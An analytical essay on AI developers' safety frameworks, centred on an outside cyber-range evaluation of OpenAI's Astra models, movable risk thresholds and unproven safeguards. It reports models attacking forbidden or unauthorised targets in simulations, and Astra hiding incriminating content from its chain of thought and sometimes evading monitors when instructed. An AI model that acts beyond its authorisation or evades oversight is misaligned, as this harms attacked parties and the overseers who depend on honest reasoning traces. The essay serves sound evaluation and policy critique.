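OpenAI rates its own models, so an independent check is especially valuable. The UK AI Security Institute provided one on 1 December. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberate way in, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, failed every time.

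The models received only a goal and formed and tested their own ideas about how to reach it. This closely matches the second condition for Critical, which is carrying out a new attack on a well-protected target from a general instruction. The institute found the behaviour supported OpenAI's rating of both models, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*.

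Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes important limits to the result. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than the researchers intended. The network was small, with no cloud services, and it had automated protection but no security team to notice the attack and respond. Another outside evaluator, Irregular, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top "Elite" category.

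The institute switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, so it tested the rating and not the countermeasures. OpenAI responded that the public version has stricter limits and that users need separate vetting for its cyber functions, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. Those restrictions are relevant, but the response doesn't show how well they work. To find out, the institute could run Zero Energy again with every safeguard on and have skilled attackers try to get the model's help.

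Outside tests do not always match a company's own results. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model so far. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack forbidden targets in 56 per cent of cases and Astra never did. On 28 September the institute (AISI) reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be true because a model may behave well in one kind of test and badly in another. But anyone making a decision based only on OpenAI's results would have missed AISI's finding.

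### Thresholds that companies can move

Critics object that companies write their own thresholds and can change them when they become inconvenient. SaferAI's researchers found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors in this way, which the researchers warn could lower standards across the industry.

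Under the conditions OpenAI attached to the clause, it must announce the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI has a fair argument for the clause, because strict limits on one model prevent little harm if attackers can easily use another that is just as capable. The weakness is that OpenAI decides whether the conditions apply.

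Developers also sometimes have good reasons to revise their frameworks. OpenAI did not monitor all of its training runs before July 2026, and it changed this after the Hugging Face incident. A fixed rule would have preserved the old practice. It would help if companies explained each revision and had an outsider judge whether it made the framework stronger or weaker. OpenAI has promised to work with other developers on common standards and to support an international approach to deciding when AI development should slow down or stop. If that succeeds, companies would no longer set the thresholds alone.

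The Astra case is some evidence against the suspicion that companies will always rate their models too low. OpenAI gave its own model the highest rating, accepted delays, and turned out to agree with a government institute. But this is only one case, and OpenAI still released the model two days after announcing the rating.

### Safeguards that do not exist yet

A framework can also list a safeguard before anyone knows how to build it. SaferAI's researchers found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards rather than specify them in advance. OpenAI replies that the science is still developing. It calls rigorous safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are harder to produce for AI than for aircraft or nuclear power stations.

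Listing a threat without a safeguard has some value if the company has promised to stop when it reaches that threat. The promise gives the company a strong reason to develop the missing safeguard, but it may also lead the company to accept one that is barely good enough.

Existing safeguards can also get worse as models improve. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI notes that this happened mostly on instruction and that Astra broke fewer rules overall in its tests. Even so, a safeguard that passed with one model needs retesting with the next, and the framework should specify what happens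 if it fails.

### Harms that build up slowly

Thresholds work well for a danger that appears when a model becomes able to do something specific, but badly for gradual harm. The medical adviser from the Arizona briefing would probably never trigger one of OpenAI's thresholds, because its patients live longer and lose control of their lives over decades, and no single version of it does anything that a test would flag as severe.

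The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) defends the narrow scope on the grounds that large, sudden and possibly irreversible harms leave no time to learn from mistakes, and so justify unusual measures such as stopping a release. A society can notice slower harms and correct them with ordinary laws. This is a good reason to treat the two kinds of harm differently, but it depends on people noticing the slower harms in time and still being willing to change course.

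OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 for similar reasons. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it explained that it would handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse, and argued that many of the challenges need solutions from society as a whole. Although one company cannot protect an election by itself, it could measure how far its newest model shifts voters' opinions, publish the result before release and name the person who decides what shift is too large. The EU's Code partly addresses this by including harmful manipulation among the risks that companies must assess.
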